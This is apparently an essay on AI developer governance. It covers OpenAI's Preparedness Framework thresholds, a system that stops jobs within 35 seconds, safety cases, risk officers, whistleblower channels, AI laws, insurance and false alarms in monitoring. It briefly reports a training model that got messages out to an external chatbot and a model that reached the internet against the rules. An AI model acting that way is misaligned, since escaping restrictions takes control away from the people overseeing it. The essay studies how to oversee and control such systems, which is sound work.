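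OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model with "High" dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

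OpenAI's Astra model was a test of this arrangement. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement.

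The threshold did have an effect. OpenAI announced that its model had reached the most dangerous level and accepted stronger safeguards, when its new monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs. But OpenAI, which wanted to sell Astra, also wrote the threshold, was revising it as the model approached, and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Barkett and colleagues' test uses the date of each revision to see whether it followed a safety event or a commercial one. It doesn't help here because the Hugging Face break-in and the approaching release were only weeks apart.

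A developer can also drop a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to pause, and in November critics cited that decision in a public statement calling the company unsafe (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November, it postponed a training run even though it had not promised to. Dropping the commitment evidently didn't stop Anthropic from being cautious, but it left outsiders with less basis for predicting when the company would pause, or for complaining if it didn't.

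Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company said in November it had met, counts expected progress as well as observed progress. This feature is worth copying because a threshold that requires proof may trigger a response too late if models improve faster than staff can measure them.

Developers need to revise thresholds because some will turn out to be badly chosen. They could do this without making evasion easy by applying a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, includes a weaker protection. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them, but it can do so up to 30 days after they take effect.

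### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a central system for stopping work on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. OpenAI therefore has one less practical excuse for letting a job continue.

But people often take much longer to decide to stop a job than a computer takes to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, gives the timings for the incident behind the September pause. A model in training got messages out to an external chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. A faster switch would have shortened only the time staff took to carry out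 the decision.

OpenAI has since automated its response in the clearest cases. If its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system calls the security team and stops the job. Under such a rule, the forbidden internet access that a team saw in May 2026 would have ended the job, regardless of how anyone interpreted it.

The Control Room covers research, which brings in no revenue directly. Withdrawing a product that thousands of companies use costs more, and executives will want to make that decision themselves. Authority to halt a product is therefore most useful if the person who holds it doesn't report to the head of sales and a restart needs someone else's signature. Otherwise a manager under pressure can reverse the halt the same day.

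OpenAI also divides a model's life into research, internal use and release to customers, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that staff should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it aspires to have them write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

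When a safety case is required, work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe. The burden of proof was the other way around on the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, when engineers had to show that flying was dangerous. Commercial pressure can still influence a safety case, because the people who write it usually want the project to continue. A developer could reduce this problem by having a separate team try to refute each case and by publishing how often that team succeeds.

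### Risk officers with pay and standing

A chief risk officer judges the dangers in other executives' plans. If she reports to the board as well as to the chief executive, she can get the board to consider a hazard that the chief executive would prefer to leave off the agenda. Internal auditors, by contrast, check whether staff follow the firm's existing rules.

The best-known evidence comes from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, earned more relative to the chief executive and worked with an active, experienced risk committee on the board. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better results during the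 crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and lend carefully, so the officer may deserve only part of the credit. The banks were also protecting their own money, while an AI developer's risk officer would often be protecting people outside the company. Still, the index is a useful guide to what an AI developer should copy because it measures the officer's pay and rank as well as whether the post exists, and an officer who earns a tenth of what the head of product earns is unlikely to win many arguments.

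Few developers' published policies include an executive risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and three other companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

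The median score for risk governance as a whole, which includes risk culture, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap was smaller for the other parts of risk management, some of which still need research. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal just by copying one another. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a firm with good practices but little documentation would score badly.

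Commercial pressure can weaken a risk officer even if she keeps her post. If the company pays her mainly in shares, every delay that worries investors costs her money. Her superiors can also reorganise her staff. OpenAI reportedly did this with its catastrophic-risk team, although the company told Constantin that the team remains (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Requiring the board to approve and announce any such reorganisation would make it harder to weaken a risk team quietly.

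A risk officer also needs the right outside contacts. Maula, Keil and Zahra (2013), in *Top Management's Attention to Discontinuous Technological Change*, studied large information and communications technology companies that invested in startups. Executives paid attention to major technological changes sooner when their company invested alongside venture capitalists, who have different contacts. Ties to companies like their own did not have this benefit. The study looked at commercial changes, so it is only indirect evidence about hazards. But if the same is true there, a risk officer will learn more from a monthly call with banks' fraud teams than from meeting her counterparts at other AI developers.

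### Channels for staff who disagree

A protected channel lets employees report a danger without going through their manager, and the company may not punish them for using it. This addresses the fear that kept bad news from Nokia's executives. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter.

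The act protects employees from retaliation only if their work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report is catastrophic or involves a breach of the act. A support analyst who has read 40 letters from banks about fraud would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it is to apply whistleblower protection. The researchers told NPR that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Evidence that a model is dangerous is often also a trade secret, so both accounts could be partly true. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House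 Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers.

The law can reduce this conflict by naming someone outside the company to whom staff may always show confidential material. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists. Employees who know this in advance have less reason to leak, and a company can less easily call a genuine warning a leak.

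### What the law requires

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
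| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three laws also require the largest developers to write down how they manage severe risks. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so in this case commercial success increases the pressure to respond. In Europe, a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice that commits it to sending its safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

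The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The European maximum for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, which is large enough to get executives' attention.

A duty to report helps a slow developer because someone has to investigate before the deadline, and an official may then ask what the company has done. But reporting duties mostly cover harm that has already happened. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face break-in therefore fits the definition awkwardly, and the internet access that staff saw in May almost certainly falls outside it.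 The European code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but it is uncertain how far the code applies to a research model that was never on sale.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which shares the lessons without naming anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI would collect warning signs before a disaster, and developers would have less to lose by reporting them.

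OpenAI's policy goes further than California's law. According to 日本時事新聞, the company investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm, and any employee can nominate an incident for public disclosure. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publishing, so a group of OpenAI's leaders still controls what outsiders learn.

Many small harms can also fall outside these rules, even if they add up to a large one. The *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on severe risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. If AI-assisted thieves took $4,000 from each of 250,000 pensioners, the total would be $1 billion, but no single theft would come close to that threshold.

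The same framework has a gap for risks that change while the model stays the same. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its safety report on each of its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed. It also promises to reassess a model when it has reason to believe that the risks are no longer acceptable. That promise covers a new kind of misuse only if someone at the company has already noticed it.

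In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply even if nobody had noticed a warning sign, and it would give signs time to appear. As a rough comparison, about 46 days passed between the first sign of trouble with OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face.

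David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The objection has some merit, since a rich developer can withstand a 90-day wait more easily than a new one. Limiting the duties to companies with high revenue would partly address this. OpenAI also supports mandatory national rules, and in the meantime has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

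### When insurance makes caution pay

Besides charging careless developers more, an insurer can monitor a developer and refuse to pay if it breaks the policy's terms. But insurance also causes moral hazard, because a company that no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the net effect depends on whether the insurer's controls reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

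In the earlier example, a delay costs a developer $500 million and prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear 20%. If an insurer covers that 20% for a fixed premium, the developer has no financial reason to delay. If the insurer lowers the premium in line with the risk, the delay saves the developer $200 million, which is still less than the delay costs. The developer would wait only if its policy also covered the harm to everyone else, because a fair premium would then fall by the full $1 billion.

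Developers are unlikely to buy such a policy voluntarily, because they would be paying for losses that currently fall on others. Trout therefore proposes a law that requires them to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

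Insurers face commercial pressure too. Trout cites critics who have found insurers charging too little to win customers, and encouraging clients to comply superficially or hide information. An insurer would also need to know how much a six-week delay reduces the risk, which few people can estimate. If Anthropic is right that the entire industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the government would have to bear the largest losses or leave them uninsured. Insurance looks more promising for large but survivable harms.

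### Rules that exist only on paper

The most serious objection to all these remedies is that a company can adopt them and carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often set up formal structures because outsiders expect them, which brings legitimacy and resources. When those structures would interfere with daily work, the organisation keeps the two apart and discourages close inspection, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A developer could appoint a risk officer, publish thresholds and open a hotline without changing its release schedule. Success might make this easier, since a rich company can afford a large compliance department whose advice other staff can ignore.

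The policies that Stelling and colleagues scored leave companies a lot of discretion over how to respond. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so each could lower its standards because the others had.

California law may encourage developers to be vague. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so making precise promises increases its legal risk. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the case might become the law's first test. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Three months later, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to meet the law's baseline requirements, while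 its *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond them. If fines apply only to breaches of the first document, OpenAI could weaken the second with little legal risk, though that may not be why it separated them.

Rules are harder to ignore when they set a deadline, name the person responsible, and require a written answer and outside verification. At OpenAI in 2026, a deadline would have forced someone to decide in May what the forbidden internet access meant. The team that saw it would have known whom to tell if a rule had named the person responsible. When employees raised worries about monitoring, executives talked about release dates; a rule requiring a written answer would have made them explain why the monitoring was adequate. An outsider could later have checked whether any of this happened, much as repeat measurements exposed the false readings from Gujarat's factories.

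Outsiders can also ask what a company has given up to follow a rule. If a release standard has never delayed a release, the developer may be very safe or may be ignoring the standard. OpenAI's alignment standards have stopped at least one planned release, that of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The price of false alarms

Rules that force a developer to respond will sometimes lead to the wrong response. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 research jobs a month, and in two of them a model escapes its restrictions. The developer's monitoring software catches 95% of escapes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs. The software will raise about 12 alarms a month, of which about ten are false.

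If each of the month's 12 alarms stops one job at a cost of $20,000, the bill is about $240,000 a month, which is cheap if it prevents even one serious break-in a year. But if each alarm stopped all frontier training for eleven days, as OpenAI did in September, the rule would require 132 days of stoppage every month. The developer would soon, and rightly, abandon it.

False alarms also make people less attentive. Staff who have investigated ten harmless jobs will be tempted to skim the next report, and managers may start to resent whoever keeps stopping the work. Delaying a good model also harms the people it would have helped. OpenAI accepts some of these drawbacks when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has.

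A developer can limit the disruption by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. It can stop a single job automatically on weak evidence, because restarting one is easy. It can then require a named person to decide within an hour whether to stop related jobs. It can reserve a general halt for a confirmed escape or for signs that several jobs share the same fault. The developer should not penalize staff who stop a job over a false alarm, or they will wait for proof next time.
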